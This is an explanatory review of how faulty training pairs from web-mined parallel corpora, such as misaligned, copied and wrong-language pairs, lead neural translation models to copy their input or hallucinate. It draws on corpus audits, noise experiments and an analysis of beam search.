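# How bad training pairs make neural sequence models copy their input or write fluent nonsense, and how many it takes

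## What is a bad training pair, and what can go wrong when a model learns from one?

A neural sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one, a news article into a summary, or a recording into a transcript. Developers train the network on examples, often millions of them, instead of writing rules for the conversion. Each example is a training pair, which consists of an input, called the source, and the output the model should produce for it, called the target or reference.

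Most large collections of training pairs come from the web, where software gathers and matches them without a human check, and many of the pairs are faulty. The target may translate a different sentence, be in the wrong language, or just copy the source. Models trained on such pairs can fail in two well-documented ways. They can copy, repeating input they should have transformed, or hallucinate, producing output that the input doesn't support, though it may read well. Most of the evidence on both failures comes from machine translation.

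### How a model writes and what training rewards

A sequence model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In an encoder-decoder model, for years the standard design in machine translation, the encoder first reads the source and computes a vector of numbers for each token. The decoder then writes the output from left to right. At each step, it uses the tokens written so far and a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Forming this sum is called attention, and the weights set how much each source token counts. The system picks a token, appends it to the output, and repeats until it picks a special end-of-sentence token.

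A decoder-only model, the design behind today's large language models, has no separate encoder. A single network takes the source and the output so far as one sequence and predicts the next token. Like an encoder-decoder model, it estimates the probability of each token given the source and the preceding output.

Training adjusts the network to make the correct tokens probable. For a source x with a target of n tokens t₁, …, tₙ, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, give the quantity to minimise, the cross-entropy loss, as

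L = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x)

with the sum running over all n tokens. A correct token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula checks that the target is a translation of the source. A target that belongs to some other sentence pulls on the network just as a good one does, and often harder, because the model finds it improbable. The earlier tokens t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ also come from the training target, so during training the model always continues a text that is already correct. In use it has to continue its own.

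A decoding method turns the trained model's probabilities into text. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial outputs at each step, where k is the beam width, so greedy search is the case k = 1. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "A" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy search picks "The" and produces an output with probability 0.18. Beam search with width 2 keeps both first tokens and finds the better output, which has probability 0.36.

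Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it sometimes produces unlikely outputs, of which there are many. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per sentence from an English–French model, and these covered only 24.9% of the total probability. Beam search with k = 5 covered 14.6%. A model can therefore give some probability to a bad output that appears under one decoding method but not another.

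### The two failures, and a score that catches only one of them reliably

Given the German sentence "das kann man nur feststellen, wenn die kontrollen mit einer großen intensität durchgeführt werden" (one can only detect something if the checks are rigorous), a German–English model that copies its input returns the German word for word. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, counted such copies and found that one of their systems returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged. They also counted partial copies, which are outputs that need fewer edits to match the source than to match the reference translation.

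The German sentence comes from *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021). Their model, trained on a set that included deliberately mismatched pairs, output "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a claim that "it is a privilege to fight". The source contains nothing about blood, history or fighting. Raunak and colleagues call such output a detached hallucination, meaning that it is fluent but completely inadequate as a translation. An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate output that repeats phrases. In their example, the source sentence is about a production volume of 30 million pizzas, and the output repeats "the us" and "has been in". They treat copying as separate from both types, although some earlier work had also counted copies as hallucinations.

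Most experiments measure damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a system's output and human reference translations. It takes the fractions p₁ to p₄ of the output's single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines them as

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

where the factor B falls below 1 if the output is shorter than the reference. A good translation in different words loses points. A copied sentence gets almost none, because a German sentence and its English reference share little beyond names, numbers and punctuation, so widespread copying shows up in BLEU at once.

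A model can hallucinate without a large drop in BLEU. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 bad pairs to 160,000 German–English pairs in four arrangements. On the ordinary test set, BLEU stayed within 0.4 points of the 33.65 scored by the model without added noise. Yet in one arrangement the model produced looping nonsense for 16 of 21 probe sentences, while the model without added noise hallucinated on none. BLEU averages over a whole test set, so a failure confined to certain inputs can barely change the score.

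### How software matches sentences on the web

Human translators don't produce enough parallel text (text in two languages with the same meaning), and for most languages they produce very little, so developers search the web for more. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) describes how several large public collections were built. For CCAligned, software looked for web pages whose addresses were the same except for a language code, split the pages into lines, and matched the lines. For WikiMatrix, software searched Wikipedia for sentences in different languages that seemed to have the same meaning. *CCMatrix* (2019) compares every sentence with every other, without first pairing up documents.

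The matching itself usually rests on sentence embeddings. A network such as LASER maps each sentence to a vector, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors whatever their language. Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, write the basic test as

a(x, y) = cos(e(x), e(y)) ≥ τ

where e(x) and e(y) are the vectors of the two sentences and τ is a threshold. A pair that reaches the threshold goes into the corpus.

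The threshold is one weak point, because the usual range of similarities differs between languages. WikiMatrix tuned its threshold on four pairs of European languages and released data for 1,620 language pairs. The embeddings are another weak point. Ibrahim and colleagues compared four embedding models on 6,654 translation directions, and the best model led on fewer than half of them (3,047). They also stress that a pair can pass this test and still be a poor translation, with omissions, additions or clumsy wording.

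Two sentences can have a high similarity without being translations of each other. In one pair that Kreutzer and colleagues found, the English sentence says that the prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson, and the Dutch sentence says that the prime minister of the Netherlands is Mark Rutte. The sentences share a structure and topic but state different facts. Wikipedia has many such pairs because its articles in different languages often cover the same subject without being translations.

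Copied pairs have several origins. Many websites are only partly translated, and Khayrallah and Koehn mention menus and copyright notices that stay in the original language. Other copied pairs come from wrong language labels. A collection crawled from jw.org, a religious website, includes a corpus labeled as English and Zambian sign language that is really English text paired with itself. Kreutzer and colleagues think that videos with sign-language interpreters on the crawled pages caused the mistake.

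Keeping only the pairs with the highest similarity scores, in the hope of getting the cleanest data, can leave a larger share of copies. If one encoder handles both languages, a sentence paired with itself has a cosine similarity of exactly 1, which no true translation can beat. Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Does Matter*, ranked the English–Tamil part of CCMatrix by embedding similarity and had people judge samples from it. In the sample from the 25,000 top-ranked pairs, 51.5% had one side copied wholly or mostly from the other, compared with 2.9% in a random sample.

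### The kinds of bad pair

In a misaligned pair, the target does not translate the source, though each side may be good text. Ranathunga and colleagues found an English sentence about a man who opens a refrigerator and sees only "the bright light" paired with a Tamil sentence about the sun, which gives light and makes everything visible. The two were probably matched because both mention light.

In a copied pair, the target is the same as the source, or nearly so. For example, an English–Sinhala corpus had the English sentence "Create a new tab in an existing window rather than creating a new window" on both sides. A copied pair for a German–English model can be German on both sides or English on both sides, and only the German ones did serious harm in Khayrallah and Koehn's tests. Some identical pairs are correct, because many names and some lists of countries look the same in both languages.

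Pairs with a wrong language have text in some third language on one or both sides. In one pair from the same English–Sinhala material, the English speaker says they would probably go to Australia to study, and the text that should be Sinhala is a Turkish translation. The translation is fine, but a system trained on this pair learns Turkish when it should be learning Sinhala.

Sentences with scrambled words are mostly created by researchers for experiments. Khayrallah and Koehn randomly shuffled the words of good sentences, so that "the production reached 30 million pizzas" might become "pizzas the million reached 30 production". They meant this as an extreme form of the disfluent text that enters a corpus from poor machine translation and lists of product features.

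Very short segments are often correct, such as "Hay bale" paired with the Lombard "Balla de fen". Some studies still count them as noise because a model trained to translate sentences may learn little from dictionary entries. Khayrallah and Koehn set the limit for a short segment at two words in one test and five in another.

Partly correct pairs are the hardest to spot. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (Meng, Wu and Monz, 2024) gives an example from ParaCrawl, a large web crawl aimed mainly at European languages. The English sentence says alcohol poisoning is the biggest cause of death, while the Dutch sentence says hunting is, and the rest matches. When Meng, Wu and Monz deliberately built similar mistranslated pairs, four common filters separated them from good pairs about as well as guessing would.

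Researchers usually make misaligned pairs for experiments by shuffling the targets of a clean corpus, which leaves source and target with nothing in common. When Meng and colleagues asked people to rate the overlap in meaning from 1 to 5, shuffled pairs averaged 1.2 and real misaligned pairs from ParaCrawl averaged 3.1. Experiments on shuffled corpora are therefore an imperfect guide to training on web data. They are a harsher test because the shuffled targets carry no usable information, but a filter can remove more of the noise beforehand.

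### How common bad pairs are

Good pairs can be the minority in raw crawled data. Khayrallah and Koehn examined 200 German–English pairs from the unfiltered 2016 ParaCrawl release and judged 23% okay. They classed 41% as misaligned and 4% as identical on both sides. Another 20% had different text in the same language on both sides, half of them in German and half in English. They also found third languages (3%), segments of five words or fewer (6%), and code or random characters (2%). Because the sample is small, the 4% figure represents only eight pairs and is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 8%.

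The curated datasets that researchers use to compare systems are much cleaner, but they still contain some bad pairs. Ott and colleagues used versions of the training data for the 2014 shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT'14) with 4.5 million English–German and 35.5 million English–French pairs. They counted a pair as a copy, even if its two sides were not identical, when at least half of its distinct words appeared on both sides, ignoring numbers and punctuation. By this definition, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs were copies. The lower rate gives about 50,000 copied pairs for German and 390,000 for French.

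In the widest audit, by Kreutzer and colleagues, 51 volunteers labelled up to 100 lines from each of 205 monolingual or bilingual corpora. They found no correct sentences in 15 of the corpora. The table below shows the results for the three collections of translations. The first four columns of figures weight all languages equally, and the last weights them by size.

| Collection | Usable | Misaligned | Wrong language | Not language | Usable, by size |
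|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (65 languages) | 29% | 29% | 9% | 31% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl v7.1 (21 languages) | 76% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix (20 languages) | 24% | 68% | 6% | 2% | 51% |

Small languages have the worst data, so the average over languages is much worse than the average over sentences. The labelling was also lenient, because volunteers had instructions to accept translation errors as long as the overall meaning was preserved, and "usable" includes boilerplate. ParaCrawl v7.1 had already been filtered, which presumably explains much of its lead over the raw 2016 release. Copied pairs have no separate column because the audit counted them as wrong language.

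A single figure per corpus also leaves out how much quality varies within it. In the English–Tamil part of CCMatrix, Ranathunga and colleagues found 13.5% of a random sample correct, compared with 45.0% near the top of the similarity ranking. For English–Sinhala, the figures were 67.0% and 92.9%. Their judges agreed only moderately, with average correlations between 0.40 and 0.57 depending on the language pair, so small differences between such percentages mean little.

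The audits of 2026 show that small languages still have this problem. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, checked the data for Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. The largest collection, part of the NLLB dataset, nominally contains 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, but 99 of 100 sampled pairs were unusable. If that sample is typical, about 90,000 pairs are usable, though this estimate is based on a single good pair and the true number could be much smaller or several times larger. In WikiMatrix, 25% of pairs were usable. Kreutzer and colleagues had rated 12% of the same Lombard–English material usable with the same set of labels. Chance alone does not easily explain the difference, so the two sets of judges seem to have used different standards. In a small training set made by human translators, 99% of pairs were usable.

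Careful collection also helps elsewhere. In a sample of 100 automatically aligned pairs from *MITRA* (2026), a corpus of ancient Buddhist texts in Sanskrit, Tibetan and Chinese, 73 matched perfectly, 16 were partly correct and 11 were wrong. For United Nations documents, where the translations are official and the documents correspond, *UPRPRC* (2025) reports accuracies of roughly 94% to 99%, depending on which of three language models judged the alignments. Copies can remain in such material even when other faults are gone. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), which describes a corpus for an Amazonian language, reports an audit of 200 pairs from recorded speech in which only four were defective, all of them identical on both sides.

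### Why noise rates from different papers do not compare directly

The noise rate is the amount of bad pairs in a training set, and papers state it in two ways. Some give the bad pairs as a share of the whole set. Others measure them against the clean part. If r is the amount of noise relative to the clean data and s its share of the mixture, then

s = r / (1 + r) and r = s / (1 − s).

Khayrallah and Koehn expressed the amount of noise as a percentage of the clean data. Their noise levels of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% therefore correspond to 4.8%, 9.1%, 16.7%, 33.3% and 50% of the whole mixture. The two measures nearly agree at low levels but differ by a factor of two at the highest, where "100% noise" means that half of the training data is clean.

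Ott and colleagues reported bad pairs as a share of the whole training set. They replaced good pairs with bad ones, whereas Khayrallah and Koehn added bad pairs to the good ones. If 10% of 270,000 clean pairs are replaced, about 27,000 become copies and 243,000 stay clean, so the model loses good data as well as gaining bad data. Meng and colleagues also used shares of a fixed total, and they trained comparison models on the remaining clean pairs alone to separate the two effects.

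Only part of real web data is bad in any given way, so measuring the share of one kind of bad pair takes a further step. Khayrallah and Koehn also added raw ParaCrawl data in an amount equal to the clean corpus. Their audit found that 4% of that data was identical on both sides, so exact copies made up only about 2% of the mixture, and misaligned pairs about 20%. Comparing this experiment with one that added "100%" artificial copies would mean comparing a mixture with 2% copies to one with 50%.

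Repetition also complicates the count. The 21,000 bad pairs that Raunak and colleagues added made up about 12% of the mixture, equal to about 13% of the original data. In one of their four arrangements, those 21,000 consisted of 21 different pairs, each repeated 1,000 times.

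## How much does each kind of bad pair damage a translation model?

Most estimates of the damage go back to one experiment by Khayrallah and Koehn. They took a clean German–English training set, added one kind of bad pair at a time, and trained a new system on each mixture. Copied pairs, with German on both sides, did far more harm than any other kind. Adding copies equal to 5% of the clean data lowered the model's BLEU score by over a third, while adding the same amount of shuffled pairs lowered it by only 0.7 points from 27.2. A later experiment with a newer kind of network also found copied targets more harmful than scrambled ones, but the damage was far smaller.

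### The German–English experiment

The clean corpus had about 83 million tokens per language and came from European Parliament debates, news commentary and EU press releases. Khayrallah and Koehn added noise equal to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100% of this corpus and kept every clean pair, so the drops in translation quality come from the bad pairs alone. The test set had 3,004 news sentences.

They trained two systems on every mixture. The neural system was a recurrent encoder-decoder network with attention, which reads a sentence token by token and updates an internal state at each step. The Transformer, which relies on attention alone, has since largely replaced this design. The other system was phrase-based and statistical, the standard technology before neural translation. It looks up short phrases in a table of translations counted from the training pairs, and a separate language model (a model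 of which word sequences are likely in English) helps it choose and order them. On clean data, the neural system scored 27.2 and the statistical one 24.0.

Khayrallah and Koehn made the misaligned, scrambled and copied pairs from the clean corpus, so a German sentence that appeared as a copied pair also appeared with its correct translation. For wrong-language pairs, they took French–English and German–French text from a collection of EU publications. They had too few short segments, so they repeated them several times, and they left out the highest noise levels for that type.

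The table shows the neural system's BLEU at each noise level. The last column shows the statistical system's BLEU at the highest level tested.

| Added pairs | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned (shuffled) | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Scrambled words, source | 26.9 | 26.6 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 25.5 | 23.7 |
| Scrambled words, target | 27.0 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
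| French source | 26.9 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 23.8 |
| French target | 26.7 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| Copies, English on both sides | 27.2 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 23.5 |
| Copies, German on both sides | 17.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Segments of up to 2 words | 27.1 | 26.5 | 26.7 | – | – | 23.8 |
| Segments of up to 5 words | 27.8 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 26.6 | – | 24.2 |
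| Raw ParaCrawl data | 27.4 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 20.9 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

Apart from the German copies and the raw web data, no kind of noise lowered the neural system's score by more than 2.2 points, even when half of the mixture was bad. Shuffled pairs lowered it by 0.7 points at the lowest noise level and 1.9 at the highest. Differences of a few tenths mean little, because each setting has only one score and in several rows the score falls and then rises as noise increases. For example, scrambled English targets gave 26.4 at the 20% level and 26.7 at the 50% level. Segments of up to five words seemed to help at low noise levels.

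English copied onto the source side lowered the score by at most 0.5 points, and French sources lowered it by 0.4. In both cases the target is still a good English sentence, so the model keeps learning to write English. But good targets can't fully explain which noise is harmless, because scrambling the source words lowered the score by 1.7 points at the 100% level, more than the 1.1 points from scrambling the target words.

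With German copies, the neural system's score fell from 27.2 to 17.6 at the lowest level. (The paper's text gives this loss as 9.6 points, which matches the scores, but its table gives 9.8.) At the 50% level the score was 3.2, and it stayed there when the number of copies doubled. The statistical system lost only 0.2 points at the lowest level and 2.9 at the highest, which was its worst result with any kind of noise. It scored 3.2 points below the neural system on clean data, but almost 18 points above it with the most copies.

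### What the damaged models wrote

The collapse happened because the neural system copied its input. At the 20% level, copied pairs made up one sixth of the training mixture, yet the neural system returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged. At the 10% level, 57% of its outputs were closer to the source than to the reference translation. The statistical system never returned more than one sentence unchanged.

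At the lowest level, copies made up about 5% of the training mixture. If the model had copied 5% of the test sentences, its BLEU score would have fallen by roughly 5%, or 1.3 points. It fell by 9.6 points, so some feature of training or decoding made the model copy more often than its training data did.

Khayrallah and Koehn also tracked the models' BLEU on a separate development set during training. With copied pairs in the data, BLEU rose at first and then fell, so the models learned some translation before copying took over. Khayrallah and Koehn describe this as overfitting to the copied part of the corpus. They point out that the training loss measures how well the model predicts each word given the correct preceding words, whereas BLEU scores what the model writes by itself, so the loss can improve while BLEU gets worse.

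Those curves probably include versions of the network worse than the final systems. Training ran until the cross-entropy loss on the development set stopped improving, but Khayrallah and Koehn built each final system by combining the four saved versions with the highest development BLEU, which favours versions from before the decline.

French targets had a very different effect. At the highest level, half of the training targets were French, but only 6.7% of the outputs were. At the lower levels, the share of French outputs was 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.7% and 3.3%. Most outputs were entirely in one language, apart from a few French words such as "façade" in English sentences. The statistical system mixed a few French words into its English and produced only one sentence that was mostly French.

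These French outputs can explain most of the BLEU loss at the higher levels. If 6.7% of the sentences score almost zero, BLEU falls by about 1.8 points, and the measured loss was 2.2. So the model seems to have translated nearly as well as before when its output was in English.

Khayrallah and Koehn think it chose English so often because the German–French pairs came from another domain. The German test sentences resembled the clean training data more than they did the EU publications, so the model could use this resemblance to pick the language. It had no such clue with the copied pairs, because their German sentences came from the clean corpus. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment didn't test it with German–French pairs from the same domain as the clean data, or with copied pairs from another domain.

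### Which faults make raw web data harmful?

Adding raw ParaCrawl data equal in size to the clean corpus lowered the neural system's score by 9.9 points but raised the statistical system's by 1.2. Misalignment was the most common fault in this data, affecting 41% of the pairs. It probably explains little of the neural system's loss, since shuffled pairs lowered the score by only 1.1 points even at the 50% level.

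Copies are the more likely cause. Pairs with identical sides made up 4% of the crawl, and German copies at the 5% level lowered the score by 9.6 points, close to the 9.9-point drop from the raw data. But the 4% figure is based on only eight pairs, and the published counts don't give their language. Identical English pairs would have done little harm. Another 10% of the crawl had different German text on each side, which Khayrallah and Koehn didn't test separately. These pairs may have contributed, since they also teach the model to output German when given German.

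### Are shuffled pairs a fair test?

Real misaligned pairs share more meaning than shuffled ones, so Meng and colleagues built artificial pairs that are closer to the real ones. For each source sentence in a clean corpus, their program searches the other target sentences for candidates of similar length whose word overlap with the true translation is above 40%. It scores the candidates for similarity to the source with LASER, the sentence-embedding network, or COMET, which estimates translation quality. The program uses the highest-scoring candidate as the false target and removes it from the pool so it can't be reused.

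The new pairs often match except for one important detail. A German sentence inviting the reader to book accommodation in Edinburgh is paired with an English sentence about Amsterdam, and "Brussels, 17 March 2015" is paired with "Brussels, 4 May 2011". When two of the authors rated how much meaning the two sides shared, the new pairs averaged 2.6 out of 5 with LASER and 2.7 with COMET, not far below the 3.1 for real misaligned pairs.

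Meng and colleagues then replaced 10, 30 or 50% of a set of 5.8 million German–English pairs and trained a large Transformer on the result. The full clean set gave a BLEU of 33.5. With the false targets LASER selected, BLEU fell to 33.0, 31.7 and 30.5.

The comparison models, trained on the remaining clean pairs alone, scored 33.3, 32.7 and 32.0. The total loss therefore splits into two terms:

total loss = (B_full − B_rest) + (B_rest − B_noisy)

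B_full is the BLEU score with all the clean pairs, B_rest is the score with only the remaining clean pairs, and B_noisy is the score with those remaining pairs plus the noise. B_full − B_rest is therefore the loss from having less clean data, and B_rest − B_noisy is the loss from the noise itself. At 10% noise, the total loss is 0.5 points, with 0.2 from missing data and 0.3 from noise. At 30%, it is 1.8 points, with 0.8 from missing data and 1.0 from noise.

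The next table gives the split at 50% for three kinds of noise. It includes a second task, low-resource English-to-Sinhala translation, which has 0.9 million pairs and uses a smaller Transformer. The clean score for that task is 22.5.

| Noise, 50% of all pairs | German–English: less clean data | German–English: noise | English–Sinhala: less clean data | English–Sinhala: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
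| Misaligned, chosen by LASER | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Misaligned, chosen by COMET | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Raw ParaCrawl data | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

For German–English, the realistic misaligned pairs lowered BLEU about as much as shuffled pairs did in the older experiment. BLEU fell by 1.9 points when Khayrallah and Koehn added as many shuffled pairs as there were clean ones. It fell by 1.5 and 2.0 points when Meng and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and misaligned pairs. Both groups tested on the same 2017 news set and had roughly three million clean pairs. Shuffling therefore seems to give a fair idea of the damage to BLEU in this language pair, but the comparison is indirect because the networks differ and Meng and colleagues did not train a translation model on shuffled pairs.

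BLEU may miss some of the harm at low noise rates. With 10% noise from LASER's false targets, the German–English model scored only 0.3 BLEU points below the one trained on the clean remainder, but 1.7 points below it on both chrF++, which counts overlapping character sequences as well as words, and COMET, used here to grade the translations. The chrF++ gap was hardly any larger at 30% and slightly smaller at 50%, so most of that damage was already present at 10%. The English–Sinhala results don't repeat this pattern. At 10% noise, the COMET scores were equal and the chrF++ scores differed by 0.2.

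### Do Transformers suffer as much from copies?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked the copy result most directly in *Error Norm Truncation*. They trained Transformers on one million clean English–French pairs and added copied pairs equal to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the clean data. Each score is an average over three training runs. BLEU was 36.5 without noise and 34.9, 33.2, 30.6, 31.0 and 28.6 with the increasing amounts of copies. Scrambling the words of the target lowered BLEU by at most 1.0 point, so copies were again more harmful.

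The Transformer lost far fewer points than Khayrallah and Koehn's recurrent network. At the 10% level, it lost 1.6 points and the recurrent network lost 16.0. At the 50% level, it lost 7.9 and the recurrent network lost 24.0. The Transformer's scores also suggest that it copied less often than copies appeared in its training data. At the 50% level, copies made up one third of that data, and copying a third of the test sentences would have lowered the score by about 12 points.

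Raw web data shows a similar gap. Meng and colleagues' German–English Transformer lost 2.4 points when they added an equal amount of raw ParaCrawl data, compared with 9.9 points in the older experiment. Both results fit the idea that Transformers resist copied pairs better than recurrent networks do.

But too much else differed between the experiments to draw a firm conclusion. Li and colleagues used another language pair, another corpus and a smaller clean set. Meng and colleagues may have used a later ParaCrawl release with fewer copies. Decoding could also matter, because Ott and colleagues found that copied pairs do more damage with wide beams than with narrow ones. Neither group trained a recurrent model on the same mixture as its Transformer, which would be the simplest way to settle the question. The collapse from 5% copies is therefore a solid result for one set-up, but it can't be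 assumed for every translation model.

The small effect of mismatched pairs on BLEU is easier to replicate. Raunak and colleagues saw little change when translating in either direction between German and English, and the largest effect came from noise that paired many different sources with the same target.

### More data and more recent tests

A larger training set can make up for some kinds of noise. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English–German Transformers on up to 512 million pairs and described the loss on test data with the formula

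L(D) = α (1/D + C)^p

where D is the number of training pairs in millions. The constants α, C and p come from fitting the formula to the results. As D grows, 1/D vanishes and the loss approaches αC^p, a floor that more data of the same kind cannot lower.

In one test, Bansal and colleagues corrupted a clean corpus by changing 10% of the characters at random, deleting 15% of the words and shuffling 10% of the pairs so that they no longer matched. They applied all three kinds of noise together, to one side of the corpus at a time. Their fitted constants give a loss floor of 0.87 for clean data, 1.00 with noise on the source side and 1.98 with noise on the target side. Errors in the target thus did much more harm, and extra data of the same quality did not remove it. The test can't show how much of this harm came from misalignment, because the three faults always appeared together. The floors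 are also for a network of one size, and the researchers leave open whether a larger one would do better.

Real web data looked less harmful in the same study. Models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions of ParaCrawl approached the same loss floor. The fitted constants imply that a model far from that floor needs about 1.8 times as many unfiltered pairs to match the loss it gets with the stronger of two filters. Even for the unfiltered version, Bansal and colleagues had already removed duplicates and pairs that failed an automatic language check. Herold, Rosendahl and colleagues (2022) found in *Detecting Various Types of Noise for Neural Machine Translation* that such a check catches almost all copied pairs. Copied pairs, the most damaging kind, were therefore probably rare even in the unfiltered data.

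A more recent Transformer test, in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025), used poor translations rather than copied or misaligned targets. An early, partly trained version of a translation model generated the flawed targets for the WMT'14 data. When half of the targets were flawed, the cross-entropy loss on the test set rose by 31.5%. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the model also saw fewer good targets. The increase therefore combines the harm from flawed targets with the harm from having fewer good ones, which Meng and colleagues measured separately. It also can't be converted directly into BLEU points.

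In other experiments, Peng and Jin avoided this problem by training for longer as they added noise, so that the model saw the same amount of correct data each time. They used GPT-2, a language model that continues text without a separate source. At high noise levels, training failed to converge until they increased the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each update of the network. When half of the data was random tokens, they needed batches twelve times as large. Averaging over more examples lets random errors cancel out, but this would help less against copied pairs, which all push the model in the same direction.

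### Languages with little data

Losing clean data lowers translation quality more when the corpus is small. Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained English–Spanish recurrent models on different amounts of text, and Khayrallah and Koehn show the resulting learning curve in the slides for their talk. Halving a corpus of 386 million words lowered the score by 0.8 BLEU points, while halving one of 6 million words lowered it by 3.5. Replacing good pairs with bad ones is therefore likely to do more damage in a small corpus, even if the bad pairs themselves are harmless.

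In Meng and colleagues' English–Sinhala test, replacing half the data with misaligned pairs containing COMET's false targets lowered BLEU from 22.5 to 14.2. The missing clean pairs accounted for only 1.7 points of the drop, and the false targets accounted for the other 6.6. Partial overlap in meaning did not prevent this damage. LASER's false targets accounted for a drop of only 2.8 points, although their rating for shared meaning was almost the same in the German–English material. Meng and colleagues do not explain the difference. Raw ParaCrawl data did no measurable damage of its own at 10% or 30%, where the model scored the same as one trained on the clean remainder, but it lowered BLEU by 1.8 points at 50%. These results come from a single low-resource language pair, so they can't show whether Sinhala is typical.

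There is less evidence on copied pairs in small languages. Herold and colleagues recreated most of Khayrallah and Koehn's noise types for Khmer–English, but they used them to test filters and did not train translation models on the noisy mixtures. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) covers a different fault, source text damaged as it is in old manuscripts. The researchers corrupted between 0 and 100% of the Coptic verses and left the French translations intact. Models trained on a larger share of damaged verses did worse on clean manuscripts, but their quality dropped less when the test text was also damaged. The researchers recommend corrupting about half of the training verses as a general compromise.

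## Why do a few copied pairs make a model copy its input?

In one of Khayrallah and Koehn's mixtures, a sixth of the training pairs were copies, yet the neural system returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged. Ott and colleagues attribute this kind of excess copying to beam search. They argue that the model learns, more or less correctly, that a copy is a rare but possible output. Beam search then looks for the single most probable output. For a long sentence, that can be the copy, because the remaining probability is spread over a great many translations.

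### How an unlikely first word leads to a full copy

If 1% of the pairs in an English–French training set have the English sentence on both sides, cross-entropy training pushes the model to give the first word of the source a probability of about 0.01 as the first word of the output. Before any output exists, the model has only the source sentence, which doesn't show whether the target is a copy. Ott and colleagues checked this on an English–French model by computing the average probability of each token in a copied sentence. The first token's probability was about equal to the share of copies in the training data. After three copied tokens, each further one had a probability close to 1.

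The jump in certainty follows from the rules of probability. Let s be the share of copied pairs and q the probability that a real translation begins with the first word of the source. Once that word stands in the output, the probability that the rest is a copy is

P(copy | first word) = s / (s + (1 − s) q)

French translations rarely begin with the English word "The". If q is 0.0001 and s is 0.01, seeing "The" raises the probability of a copy from 1% to 99%. A name or number that looks the same in both languages is weaker evidence of a copy. With q = 0.05, the probability rises to 17%, and the model needs more tokens to distinguish a copy from a translation.

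An example with made-up numbers shows why this matters for search. Suppose the first token of a copy has probability 0.01 and each later token has probability 0.99, while each token of a translation has probability 0.75. If both are n tokens long, the copy has probability 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) and the translation has probability 0.75^n.

| Length in tokens | Translation | Copy | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
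| 5 | 0.24 | 0.0096 | Translation |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.0091 | Translation |
| 15 | 0.013 | 0.0087 | Translation |
| 17 | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | Copy |
| 20 | 0.0032 | 0.0083 | Copy |
| 30 | 0.00018 | 0.0075 | Copy |

The copy loses nearly all its probability at the first token and very little afterwards, while the translation loses a quarter at every token. If a is the probability of starting a copy, c the probability of each further copied token and t the probability of each translated token, the copy wins when

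n > ln(c/a) / ln(c/t)

which is 16.6 here. Because a stands inside a logarithm, removing copies from the data helps only slowly. With a tenth as many copies (a = 0.001), the copy still wins from 25 tokens on. The quality of the translation model matters a good deal. If it translates at 0.85 per token, the copy wins only from 31 tokens on, and at 0.65 it wins from 11.

The search must also keep the copy until it becomes more probable than the other partial outputs. Greedy search drops the copy in this example because it keeps only the most probable first word. A beam of width k keeps the copy only if fewer than k other first words have a probability above 0.01, and the copy must then stay among the k best partial outputs for the next few steps. A wide beam is more likely to keep the copy than a narrow one, so a more thorough search can give a worse result.

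Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, recorded step by step how a copy of the input overtook a translation during beam search. Their Transformer had been trained on pairs with English on one side, and they asked it to translate from French to German, a combination it had never seen. The input was a French sentence meaning "We now have an excellent relationship". The German "Wir" had a probability of 0.33 as the first word. The French "Nous" was not in the top five, so a beam of width 5 dropped it, but a beam of width 20 kept it. Its probability was between 0.016 and 0.027, based on the recorded figures. After seven tokens, the French copy had a probability of 0.0040, just above the best German candidate at 0.0039. The wider beam finally returned an English sentence, which had also risen from a low start, with a first-word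 probability of 0.028.

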